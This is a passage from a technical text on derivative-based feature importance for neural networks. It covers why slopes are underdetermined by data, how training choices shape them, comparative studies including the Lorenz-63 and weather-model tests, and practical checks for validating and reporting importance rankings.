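The expression in brackets is zero everywhere on the circle, so the two models make identical predictions for all the data. The mean absolute derivatives of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 in the simpler model, and 6.40 and 6.37 in the other.

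Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates it. If the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, one can construct a function that is zero on the surface but has almost any chosen slopes perpendicular to it. Adding that function to a model changes its derivative scores without changing any prediction on the surface. *How to track your tangent space* stresses that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary perpendicular slopes, because the network's capacity, the optimisation process and any penalties constrain them. In its experiments, the perpendicular part of the slopes was highly informative.

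The data determine the slopes when the inputs vary in every direction and the model fits the target function exactly, because two smooth functions that agree throughout a region have the same slopes there. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a setting in which all exact fits have the same average gradient outer product, even though their hidden units differ. Different internal weights therefore don't by themselves make a derivative score ambiguous.

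### Penalties, starting values and stopping times

When several sets of slopes fit equally well, the details of training determine which set the model ends up with. With the duplicate inputs, a small ridge penalty leads to a = 0.5, because a² + (1 − a)² is smallest there. A penalty on absolute coefficients rules out 10 and −9, but it is the same for 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, since the absolute values of each pair add up to 1.

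Suppose least squares gives coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5 for the regression with a correlation of 0.99. Ridge regression with a penalty weight of 10 multiplies their sum by 0.95 and their difference by 0.09, which gives 0.57 and 0.39. These happen to be close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.5, but the penalty would pull the coefficients together in the same way if the true values were 1 and 0.

The split also depends on units. If a data file contains floor area in both square metres and square feet, and the analyst doesn't standardise the columns, a small ridge penalty gives the square-foot column 99% of the combined effect. The square-foot values are larger, so a smaller coefficient produces the same effect and incurs a lower penalty.

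Gradient descent has a similar effect without any penalty. With duplicate inputs, each step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. Training ends at 0.5 and 0.5 if the coefficients start at 0 and 0, but at 2.5 and −1.5 if they start at 3 and −1. More data or more steps would not change this.

With a correlation of 0.99, the difference does change, but slowly. If training starts from 0 and 0 with a step size of 0.1, and least squares would again give 1.5 and −0.5, the coefficients develop as follows:

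| Steps | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Between 100 and 10,000 steps, the training error falls by less than 2%, but the ratio of the two derivative scores rises from 1.5 to 3. An analyst who stops training when the error levels off is therefore also affecting the relative scores, probably without noticing.

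Adding random noise to the inputs during training creates data in the missing directions. In a linear model, this is equivalent to a ridge-type penalty and again gives the duplicates 0.5 and 0.5. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the best possible classifier is undefined away from the data surface, so noise or a similar addition is needed to define its slopes there. They also found that noise and penalties on the size of the gradient both made image classifiers' predictions less sensitive to changes that lead off the surface.

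### Neural networks and their initial weights

Neural networks start from random weights, and some of that randomness can survive training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for classifiers with one hidden layer and data on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step adds multiples of data points to a hidden unit's weights. These points all lie on the surface, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the surface keeps its random starting value.

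The resulting slopes can be large. If half of the hidden units are active at a data point and half of the input directions are perpendicular to the surface, then by the theorem, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least 0.35, with probability close to 1 when there are many inputs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of data points. For comparison, *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) estimates that typical slopes between data points shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs, which is roughly 0.03 for 1,000 inputs.

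Melamed and colleagues trained only the hidden layer, with plain or stochastic gradient descent. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on squared weights reduced the perpendicular slopes. The argument about training steps doesn't need a classification loss. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses a more general form of it, in which all changes to a network's first-layer weights are combinations of the input data if training doesn't use weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights at each step). Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can produce changes that aren't combinations of the input data.

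Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the gradients of trained image classifiers. They generated images of handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels that varied in only ten ways, so they knew exactly which surface the images lay on. They divided the length of the gradient's projection onto this surface by the length of the whole gradient. A random direction would give a ratio of about 0.1. A network with over 99% test accuracy averaged 0.31, so about 90% of the squared length of its gradient was perpendicular to the surface. A network trained on images deliberately altered to mislead it averaged 0.68.

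During ordinary training, this fraction rose quickly from the random level and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. It was also lower when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same images to 65,536 pixels, which adds inputs but no new ways for the images to vary. They also proved that a classifier can make no test errors even when its gradients are perpendicular to the surface for almost half of the data.

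Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, dealt with the same freedom when they trained several image models to rely on different features by rewarding gradients at right angles to each other. Two models can meet that condition by differing only in directions in which natural images don't vary, in which case they make identical predictions for every natural image. The researchers therefore also penalised the part of each gradient that pointed off the data surface, which typically had no effect on accuracy for familiar kinds of images, so accuracy on such images evidently does little to determine these slopes.

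### The Lorenz-63 test

These studies from 2022 and 2023 concern classifiers, and they don't compare the slopes with known correct values. A study of a regression network from August 2026 does. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that form a simple model of convection and behave chaotically:

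dx/dt = 10 × (y − x)

dy/dt = x × (28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x × y − (8/3) × z

The network receives x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later. It has three hidden layers of ReLU units and an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data. Because the equations are known, differentiating them gives the exact slope of each future value with respect to each current value without using the network. There are nine such slopes per data point.

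Higgs and colleagues tested seven explanation methods in three families. The first is plain gradients. The second consists of methods that roughly multiply the gradient by the input's value, including three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The third, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, compares each data point with a chosen baseline. For each family, they built a reference by putting the exact physical slopes into that family's formula, and they compared the methods' results with it at 500 points.

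| Agreement with the physical reference | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching signs | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The range of 0.86 to 0.99 leaves out one version of relevance propagation, which ignores negative contributions. The high correlations support the derivative score because they show that, overall, this network's slopes were close to the physical ones. The low correlations don't count against any method, because they compare a slope with a slope multiplied by the input's value, and these have different sizes even when both are exactly right. Signs match more often across families because the equations largely fix the signs of the slopes.

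The network's explanations agreed least with the physical references where it forecast best, in the two wing-shaped lobes of the Lorenz system's path. Nearby starting points stay close together in the lobes, while small differences grow quickly in the unstable region between them. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can have many different wrong slopes and still forecast well. The Lorenz data also lie close to thin sheets in three-dimensional space, which may leave the slopes perpendicular to a sheet poorly determined.

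Part of this pattern may come from measuring agreement at single points by the angle between the network's slopes and the exact ones. An error of a given size affects this angle more where the true slopes are small. If the true slopes are 10 and 1 and the network has 10 and 2, one minus the cosine of the angle is 0.005. If the true slopes are 1 and 1 and the network has 1 and 2, it is 0.051. Slopes are typically large in the unstable region, so the angles could be better there even if the slope errors were no smaller. Agreement was also only loosely related to forecast error. For most of the methods, agreement improved with the ratio of the system's strongest to its weakest response to a small change. The forecast error also rose with this ratio, but the rank correlation was only 0.23. The study shows that a high R² doesn't guarantee accurate slopes everywhere, but it doesn't show that better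 forecasts go with worse slopes in general.

### Convection and weather models

The Lorenz network has three inputs and plenty of data. Chen, Zhan and colleagues ran a harder test in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (October 2026). They simulated a layer of fluid heated from below and trained four types of network to forecast its temperature and velocity on a grid of 128 by 64 points. That gives each network 24,576 inputs, but the 50 training simulations contain only about 17,500 stored states, so the data could not determine every slope of even a linear model without further assumptions.

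All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. To compare slopes, they took the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead and differentiated it with respect to the earlier states. An adjoint model, which works backwards through the simulation's own equations, gave the correct slopes:

| Network | Forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity to the correct slopes | Mean relative error of the slopes |
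|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | best | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | second | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | third | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | worst | about 0.3 | about 2 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two sets of slopes have the same pattern, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. A network with slopes of zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1, and three of the four networks had larger errors than that. The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its slopes were no better than those of the worst forecaster.

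Chen, Zhan and colleagues also changed the starting states by small but finite amounts and ran each network again. Each network's gradients predicted its response well, so the gradients described the networks correctly. The networks themselves responded differently from the fluid. The researchers suspect that the networks' architectures caused the differences, but say that confirming this would take experiments that vary one design choice at a time.

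*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) computed slopes for two weather models, GraphCast, which is a neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. It compared them with slopes from MPAS-A, a conventional weather model. One test asked which conditions six hours earlier would affect the weather at a point in the jet stream. In MPAS-A, these conditions lay upstream. GraphCast showed no upstream sensitivity to temperature, and it showed a strong sensitivity at the point itself that MPAS-A lacked. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times that of MPAS-A. NeuralGCM's patterns were more plausible but noisy at several altitudes.

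Numerical error can't explain these results, since a check of GraphCast's derivatives agreed to 15 digits. Correlation between neighbouring places might explain them, because a network can often use the local wind as a substitute for the wind upstream. However, some of the difference in humidity could be real, because the slopes for MPAS-A leave out processes such as convection and radiation, which the learned models include. Higgs and colleagues summarise the version that the same researchers published in 2026, which has the same main findings. They also describe a more encouraging comparison by Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) of a learned and a physical model of the storm Xynthia. Both sets of slopes identified the same narrow band of moist air as the main cause of the storm's intensification.

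Most regression problems have no physical equations to check the slopes against. Chen, Zhan and colleagues had none for a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They checked instead that the slopes were stable when they left out single events, matched the network's response to larger changes, and agreed with what climate scientists already know. They describe this as consistency with established knowledge rather than direct validation.

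### Remedies and the questions they answer

Several methods reduce the ambiguity, but each one replaces the original question. For the duplicate inputs and f = a × x1 + (1 − a) × x2, they give:

| Method | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | from 0.5 and 0.5 to 10 and 9, depending on a | How does the prediction change if one input moves alone? |
| Grouping | 1 for the pair | How does it change if both move together? |
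| Projection onto the data | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much does each input contribute along the directions in which the data vary? |
| Conditional shuffling | 0 and 0 | How much do the predictions depend on what each input adds to the other? |
| Averaging over refits | depends on the training method | What slopes does this training method typically produce? |

Grouping works best when the analyst can name a realistic joint change. Suppose that in a set of rental flats, each extra room comes with about 15 square metres of floor area. One model has slopes of 10 euros per square metre and 50 euros per room, and another has slopes of 14 euros and −10 euros. The room slopes have opposite signs, but both models predict that adding a 15-square-metre room raises the rent by 200 euros. The analyst has to add the signed changes before taking absolute values. Adding the duplicates' separate scores would give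 19 for the model with a = 10, when the correct slope for the pair is 1.

Shuffling the duplicates together likewise gives a permutation importance of 2 for every a. But a grouped score can't rank the inputs within a group, and grouping by correlation would miss the dependence in the circle example. For weather data, Higgs and colleagues suggest "super-features", groups of variables that belong together physically. Some researchers instead drop correlated inputs before training. This produces a different model, in which a remaining input may also act as a substitute for the dropped ones.

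**Projection onto the data** removes the perpendicular part of each gradient. For roughly flat data, the analyst can use principal components to find the directions to keep. For curved data, Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and reconstructs it. After projection, both models on the circle get the same scores, 0.50 for x1 and 0.32 for x2. But the model f = x1 never uses x2, so the projected score no longer describes what that model responds to. Projection also depends on the inputs' units, because rescaling an input changes which directions are perpendicular. It may also discard useful information, because *How to track your tangent space* found the perpendicular part informative.

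A related option is to move one input and let the others change as they usually do in the data. In the regression with a correlation of 0.99, raising x1 by 1 goes with an average rise of 0.99 in x2. The combined slope is 1.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 1.005 for coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, and 0.995 for coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, so the two models now give nearly the same result. As with projection, an input that the model does not use can have a nonzero slope because it is correlated with inputs that the model does use.

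**Conditional shuffling**, which takes replacement values only from similar cases, reduces the effect of undetermined slopes but removes it only if the inputs are exact copies. For coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, the mean squared changes in the predictions are 4.5 and 0.5 under ordinary shuffling, and 0.090 and 0.010 under conditional shuffling. The conditional values are tiny compared with the variance of the predictions, which is about 1, so a reader can see that neither input matters much once the other is known. The ratio is still nine to one, so a chart of percentages would look the same as before.

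Averaging signed slopes over refits reduces their random part. Melamed and Caruana proved that when two one-hidden-layer networks start from different random weights, the perpendicular parts of their gradients are almost uncorrelated. Averaging the signed slopes of 16 such networks at each data point therefore shrinks the perpendicular part to about a quarter of its length, while averaging absolute slopes would keep most of it.

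The same paper uses this fact to explain a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network's input has 32,000 dimensions, but 6,000 are enough to capture nearly all the variation. The method trains extra networks and keeps the words whose gradients are small and point in similar directions across networks. For one negative review, it selected phrases such as "poor story", while the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral. This single example illustrates the method but does not measure its accuracy.

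Refits can also agree for reasons unrelated to the data. If all refits of the duplicate model start from 0 and 0, they all end at 0.5 and 0.5. Varying the starting weights would show that other slopes fit equally well, but a strong ridge penalty would still make the refits agree. Resampling the data shows how uncertain the slopes are but doesn't correct them. If least squares gives 1.5 and −0.5 by chance, refits on resampled versions of the same 100 data points will average close to 1.5 and −0.5, because they share the same accidental pattern. Only new data in which the two inputs vary separately can determine their separate slopes.

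## How the score performs in comparative tests

Studies disagree about how well derivative scores rank features by importance. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies judge the rankings against very different standards.

### The trout dispute

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven ways to rank the inputs of a neural network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. One method used partial derivatives. The others combined the network's weights, added noise to one input at a time, traced the prediction as one input varied, or added and removed inputs step by step. Gevrey and colleagues found the partial derivative method the most useful because it gave the most complete results. The noise and weight methods ranked the inputs well but were unstable, and the ordinary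 stepwise method did worst.

Nobody knew the true importance of the habitat features, so these verdicts don't show which rankings were right. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, made this objection and repeated the comparison on simulated data, where they had set the relationships. They measured how similar each method's ranking was to the true one. The connection weights method averaged 0.92, while the other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.74. Olden had helped to introduce connection weights two years earlier.

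The two studies reached different conclusions because Gevrey and colleagues asked which method is most informative to an ecologist, while Olden and colleagues asked which one recovers the relationships in the data. The test on simulated data is stricter, but it tests the network and the ranking method together. If the network has learned too steep a slope for a weak input, a method that describes the network correctly does worse on the test. Of the four questions about importance, this test comes closest to the one about information, because it compares rankings with the relationships in the data, not with how the network uses the inputs.

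For each hidden unit, the connection weights method multiplies the weight from the input to the unit by the weight from the unit to the output, then adds up the products. In the small ReLU network used earlier, this gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 4 for x1 and −1 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = −5 for x2. These are the slopes at points where both hidden units are above zero. At other points, one or both units are off and the slopes differ. Over the four data points, the mean absolute derivatives are 3 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. Connection weights therefore rank x2 first, while the derivative score ranks x1 first.

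Connection weights ignore where the data lie, so they can miss an input altogether. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The connection-weight score for x is then 1 − 1 = 0, although the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Tests on simulated data would not reveal this failure if every simulated relationship only rose or only fell.

### Agreement between methods

Ten years later, de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, looked at how much rankings change when the network is retrained. Their data came from 858 bus passengers in Granada, who rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. They trained 50 networks of the same design from different random starting weights and applied four ranking methods to each.

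Most of the networks that de Oña and Garrido trained had an average error below 5%, but the rankings varied widely. With partial derivatives, any of the 12 inputs could have a relative importance anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. This is strong evidence against Pizarroso and colleagues' expectation that accurate networks have the same derivatives. Some of the variation may come from positive and negative slopes cancelling out, because de Oña and Garrido's formula averages the slopes with their signs.

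Averaging each method's scores over the 50 networks made the rankings much more alike. These are the averages for five of the inputs, as percentages of the highest score:

| Input | Tracing one input | Adding noise | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 78 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Information | 64 | 43 | 67 | 71 |
| Accessibility | 17 | 8 | 15 | 37 |
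| Cleanliness | 3 | 7 | 27 | 44 |

Across all 12 inputs, the rank correlation between partial derivatives and tracing is 0.93. The percentages differ more than the ranks, partly because the noise method measures squared changes. The square roots of its scores for speed and information are about 80% and 65%, close to the tracing results. The partial-derivative percentages are closer together, probably because averaging widely scattered values pulls them towards the middle.

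De Oña and Garrido take the agreement between methods, and with earlier studies of bus passengers, as support for their approach. But all four methods were applied to the same 50 networks, so they can share an error from training. For example, with two duplicate inputs and a small ridge penalty, slopes and permutation importance both give the inputs equal importance, although any other split would fit the data equally well. We therefore can't answer any of the four questions from agreement alone.

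The comparison recommends partial derivatives least because their scores vary most between networks. This variation would be a fault if the networks all responded to their inputs in the same way, but if they respond differently, a score that describes each network correctly must vary too. The comparison can't distinguish these two cases.

### Choosing inputs for another model

Akazan and Mbingui used the spread-scaled score, which they call KAN-SI, to select inputs. They trained a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection, and ranked its inputs by the score. They then trained other models on only the top 20%, 40% or 60% of the inputs. For regression, they used ridge regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, and evaluated each by its R² on held-out data.

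The four data sets contain 20,640 records of Californian housing, 442 diabetes patients, 53,940 diamonds and 500 simulated cases. Each has eight or ten inputs. The study tabulates separate regression results only at 60%. Averaging those over the four models gives:

| Method of selection | California | Diabetes | Diamonds | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, no selection | 0.761 | 0.407 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
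| KAN-SI | 0.757 | 0.392 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Permutation importance in a random forest | 0.759 | 0.391 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Lasso | 0.751 | 0.404 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information | 0.757 | 0.381 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Recursive elimination | 0.750 | 0.405 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Sum of absolute curve coefficients | 0.677 | 0.237 | 0.953 | 0.936 |

Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero. Mutual information measures how strongly the outcome depends on each input alone. Recursive elimination repeatedly fits a support vector machine and drops the weakest inputs.

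The study reports the 20% and 40% results only as part of averages over all three levels. On the Californian data, this average R² was roughly 0.01 to 0.03 lower with KAN-SI than with all inputs, both for the random forest and for XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree methods. On the simulated data, the selection methods barely differed.

KAN-SI is therefore a competitive way to select inputs, but it has no clear advantage over simpler methods. Lasso and recursive elimination did slightly better on the diabetes data, but with five folds each test set contains only about 88 patients, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The score is quick to compute once the network is trained. On the diamond data it took 0.13 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for permutation importance, but training the network took 528 seconds.

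This test can't detect most differences between rankings. Keeping 60% of eight inputs means keeping five, and all 720 rankings with the same top five inputs get the same result. Ridge regression on the Californian data has an R² of 0.5854 with both KAN-SI and mutual information, which suggests that the two methods often kept the same five inputs.

More importantly, the test measures the information that the selected inputs carry together, not what the first network relied on, so a correct ranking can do worse than an incorrect one. Suppose x1 and x3 are independent standard normal inputs, x2 is a copy of x1, and the outcome is 1.2 × x1 + 0.5 × x3. A model that predicts 0.6 × x1 + 0.6 × x2 + 0.5 × x3 makes no errors. Its slopes correctly rank x1 and x2 ahead of x3, but a new model trained on only those two reaches an R² of 0.85. A ranking that wrongly put x3 ahead of x2 would keep x1 and x3,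 and the new model would reach an R² of 1.

KAN-SI tended to keep similar inputs on the diamond data. When Akazan and Mbingui kept 40% of the inputs, those chosen by KAN-SI had an average absolute correlation of 0.33 with each other, compared with 0.27 among all inputs. To find out whether KAN-SI describes the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, they would have to compare its scores with changes in that network's own predictions.

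### Loss of accuracy as the yardstick

In a July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues applied three feature-importance methods to the same pollution-mapping network in one region. The network's inputs are layers of map data, called channels. In the first method, they set all of a channel's values to zero. In the second, they shuffled the channel between validation samples. For both, they recorded the rise in mean absolute error at monitoring stations. In the third, they averaged the absolute gradient of the squared error with respect to each channel.

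Zeroing and shuffling both identified the coarse pollution forecast and the maps of built-up areas as the main inputs. Satellite measurements of airborne particles and population density had slightly negative scores, meaning the predictions improved a little without them. The gradient score, by contrast, gave noticeable percentages to most channels.

Zeroing and shuffling both measure how much the model's accuracy depends on a channel, and they use the same model, stations and measure of error. They should therefore often agree, and shouldn't count as two independent methods against one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a channel can strongly influence the output without improving accuracy, as a noise input does in an overfitted model. But they take the gradient of the error, not of the model's output, so the comparison doesn't show how the plain derivative score would rank the channels.

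The small negative scores are also weak evidence that a channel is useless, because the model's R² at new stations and times across Europe is only 0.24. A lot of unexplained variation can hide a small effect when the measure is absolute error, as in the example of the balcony and the pool.

The methods also differ in how much of the input they consider. Shuffling replaces a channel throughout a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, while each gradient describes a change in one pixel. If a prediction has a slope of 0.001 in each of the 4,096 pixels of one channel, raising the whole channel by 1 raises the prediction by about 4.1. If another channel has slopes of 0.002 in half of its pixels and −0.002 in the other half, its mean absolute derivative is twice as large, but raising the whole channel has no effect. For inputs such as wind, which change gradually across a map, the combined effect of many pixels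 is usually more relevant than the effect of one pixel.

In August 2026, Robinson and colleagues published a comparison using data from topology. They trained networks to classify three-dimensional spaces from long sequences of integers. To interpret a network, they trained a second one to reproduce its outputs from ten summary features, then ranked those features by gradient-based saliency, permutation importance and SHAP. Across six classification tasks and two encodings of the sequences, saliency and permutation importance ranked the same feature first in five of twelve cases.

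In a task that separates two families of spaces, saliency ranks the largest number in each sequence as the second most important feature, but permutation importance and SHAP leave it out of their top three. Robinson and colleagues report that in such cases, neither removing the feature nor predicting from it alone showed it to be comparably important.

This feature has an extremely long tail, with a skewness of 49. A few huge values inflate its standard deviation, so ordinary cases differ by only tiny amounts after standardisation. A network can distinguish them only with a steep slope, which may explain the high saliency. But in five of the six tasks with the basic encoding, all three methods tended to rank less skewed features higher, although this tendency was usually weakest for saliency.

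The saliency ranking also has support in a task that asks whether a space is a homology sphere, which by definition depends on whether the determinant of a certain matrix is 1 or −1. With the basic encoding, saliency ranks the determinant first, while permutation importance ranks three features computed from the matrix's eigenvalues highest. A random forest given only the determinant matched the original network's decisions with a balanced agreement of 95%. This shows that the determinant carries nearly all the information about those decisions, but not that either network relied on it. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a network could get much of the same information from them.

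The permutation scores measure how much the second network's accuracy relies on each feature. They describe the original classifier only as far as the second network reproduces it. The second network's R² on held-out data ranged from 0.19 to 0.99 across the twelve cases.

The saliency score also differs from the mean absolute derivative. It multiplies each hidden unit's effect on the output by the unit's current value and by its weight from the input, then adds the results. In the small ReLU network at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, this gives 14 for x1 and −13 for x2, while the slopes are 4 and −5. The two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders by absolute value at that point, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about averaged derivatives.

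### Plausible rankings

Some studies judge a ranking by whether it makes sense. Beaglehole and colleagues trained xRFM on the California housing data and ranked the inputs by their mean squared derivatives. Longitude came first, which they consider sensible because California's beaches and major cities tend to be in the west, where homes may cost more.

The explanation is reasonable. California's coast runs diagonally, so longitude alone doesn't determine the distance to the sea, but at a fixed latitude, moving a house east takes it inland. However, a ranking with latitude or residents' income at the top would also have been easy to explain, so a reasonable explanation is weak evidence for this ranking.

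Judging a ranking by its plausibility also compares it with what we expect of California house prices, not with how the model responds to its inputs. If xRFM had learned an absurd slope, a correct score would reflect it and so look implausible. Checking scores against known answers is a better test, such as the exact slopes in the Lorenz-63 study or the Sobol indices used in the g-function test and the tests of global activity scores. Beaglehole and colleagues leave it to future work to compare their rankings with Shapley values, other gradient-based scores and the importance scores of tree models.

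## Checking and reporting a ranking

Nobody knows the correct ranking for most fitted models, so an analyst has to look for errors indirectly. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. Their order also matters because an early mistake, such as one in the units, spoils every later comparison.

### Question, units and pipeline stage

The first check is to write down the claim that the ranking should support and identify what kind of claim it is. "An error in this sensor would shift the prediction most" is a claim about sensitivity, so the mean absolute derivative suits it. "The model would predict badly without good data on this input" is about how much the model's accuracy depends on the input, so it needs permutation importance. "This input is the most informative about rents" is about information, which no score of a single fitted model measures.

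The second check shows which units the gradient is in and at which stage of the pipeline it is taken. At a few data points, the analyst moves a raw input by a small step, runs the whole pipeline and compares the resulting slope with the software's gradient. Suppose the software returns 196 euros for floor area and the slope is 12 euros per square metre. The ratio is 16.3, which is the standard deviation of floor area in square metres, so the software's gradient is already per standard deviation. If the ratio varies from point to point, there is a nonlinear step, such as a logarithm, between the raw input and the network.

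### The distribution of slopes

An average doesn't show how much the slopes vary, so the next step is to plot a histogram of each input's derivatives. NeuralSens, the R package by Pizarroso and colleagues, draws these plots. A narrow peak away from zero means the slope is nearly constant, and a narrow peak at zero means the model hardly uses the input. A wide distribution means the slope depends on where the data point lies.

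It is hard to say how narrow a peak has to be before the effect counts as linear. Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, propose a test for nonlinearity. They retrain the network many times on altered data in which the input's effect is linear, and check whether the original network's slopes vary more than those of the retrained networks. In simulations with 500 data points, the test detected four kinds of nonlinear effect in 86% to 100% of trials, and wrongly flagged a linear effect as nonlinear in 5%.

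Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, summarise the distribution with what they call an α-curve. It replaces the single average with a family of generalised means, one for each number α from 1 upwards:

M(α) = ((|g₁|^α + … + |gₙ|^α) / n)^(1/α)

Here gᵢ is the slope at data point i, M(1) is the mean absolute derivative, and M(2) is the square root of the mean squared derivative. As α increases, the steepest points count for more, and M(α) rises or stays flat, approaching the largest absolute slope in the data.

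In an example with three inputs and 100 data points, input A has a slope of 1 everywhere. Input B has slopes spread evenly between 0 and 2. Input C has a slope of 0.1 at 98 points and 10 at the other two.

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.34 | 3.76 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.68 | 7.83 |
| Largest slope | 1 | 2 | 10 |

C ranks last by mean absolute derivative but first from α = 2 onwards. A gentle rise like B's is typical of an ordinary curved effect. A steep rise like C's means that a small part of the data has much larger slopes than the rest, and the analyst should look at those points. Here, two points account for 67% of C's mean absolute derivative. If they are data errors, removing them lowers C's curve to 0.1 at every α. If they are genuine, the analyst should report where the steep region is.

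The different values of α also correspond to different kinds of input error. Suppose every recorded value of an input could be wrong by up to a small amount e. The predictions can then change by at most e × M(1) on average, or e × M(2) in root mean square. If instead the total error is fixed but can be distributed across the data points in any way, the worst case puts all of it on the data point with the steepest slope, so the largest slope determines how much the predictions can change. Pizarroso and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

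They also write that the curve is flat only if the model is linear in that input. This isn't quite true for slopes at a finite set of data points, because the curve ignores signs. If f = x1 × x2 and x2 is always 1 or −1, the curve for x1 is flat at 1, although raising x1 has opposite effects in the two groups, which would appear as two peaks in the histogram.

Pizarroso and colleagues include the test function x1² + 2 × x2 + 0.1 × ∛x3, evaluated at 50,000 points with standard normal inputs. The cube root is almost flat for most values of x3 but infinitely steep at zero, and the α-curve for x3 rises rapidly once α is above 4. Overall, x3 accounts for only 0.13% of the variance of the output. Moving it from −1 to 1 changes the output by 0.2, while the same move in x2 changes it by 4. SHAP and permutation importance give x3 little importance, which Pizarroso and colleagues see as a failure to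 detect its local effect. These low scores correctly reflect how little the model relies on x3, while the α-curve correctly reflects the effect of tiny changes near zero. The curve also has no stable value at high α, because the true mean squared derivative is infinite. With more data, some points would lie even closer to zero and the largest slope would keep growing.

Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can distort the curve at high α and that a steep rise can come from either a nonlinear effect or an interaction. The inputs also need comparable scales, so an analyst can multiply each whole curve by its input's standard deviation.

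### Larger steps, refits and noise inputs

Next, the analyst checks whether the slopes also describe larger changes. The analyst moves each input up and down by one standard deviation, averages the absolute change in the prediction and divides this average by the spread-scaled score. For a linear model, the ratio is 1. For the rippled input in the section on function shapes, it is about 0.04. A ratio far above 1 means the prediction changes mainly between the data points, as it does with saturation or jumps. If the ratio is far from 1 for any input, the ranking holds only for small changes.

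Refitting the model shows whether the ranking changes when training is repeated. A reasonable minimum is 20 refits with different random seeds and 20 on resampled data. If the scores vary between seeds while accuracy stays the same, the data don't determine the slopes, or training stopped too early. If the scores vary only between resamples, the dataset is probably too small. It helps to report how often one input scored higher than another, for example in 38 of 40 refits.

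Scores that are stable in an easy case may not be stable elsewhere. In the NeuralSens paper, Pizarroso and colleagues trained networks with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units on simulated data with three independent inputs and little noise. The scores barely varied once a network had enough units to predict precisely. But in de Oña and Garrido's bus-passenger survey, the scores differed widely between refits.

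Irrelevant inputs also get positive scores, because noise in the slopes doesn't cancel once the signs are removed. In the NeuralSens data, the irrelevant input had a root mean square derivative of 0.030, so a score of 0.03 in that model is no evidence of a real effect. The slope for x2, about 0.5, is about 17 times as large.

An analyst can find this floor by adding columns of noise to the inputs and refitting the model. Shuffled copies of a real input work well because they have the same distribution as the original. One noise column is too few, because an irrelevant input that is independent of the other inputs has a 50% chance of outscoring it. With 19 noise columns, the chance of outscoring all of them is 5%.

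The noise floor is too low for correlated inputs. Their slopes are less certain, so an irrelevant input can easily score above the floor. A better comparison is to predict the input from the other inputs, add shuffled residuals to those predictions, and refit the model with the result in place of the original input. The replacement keeps roughly the same correlations but contains no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide.

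### Horel and Giesecke's significance test

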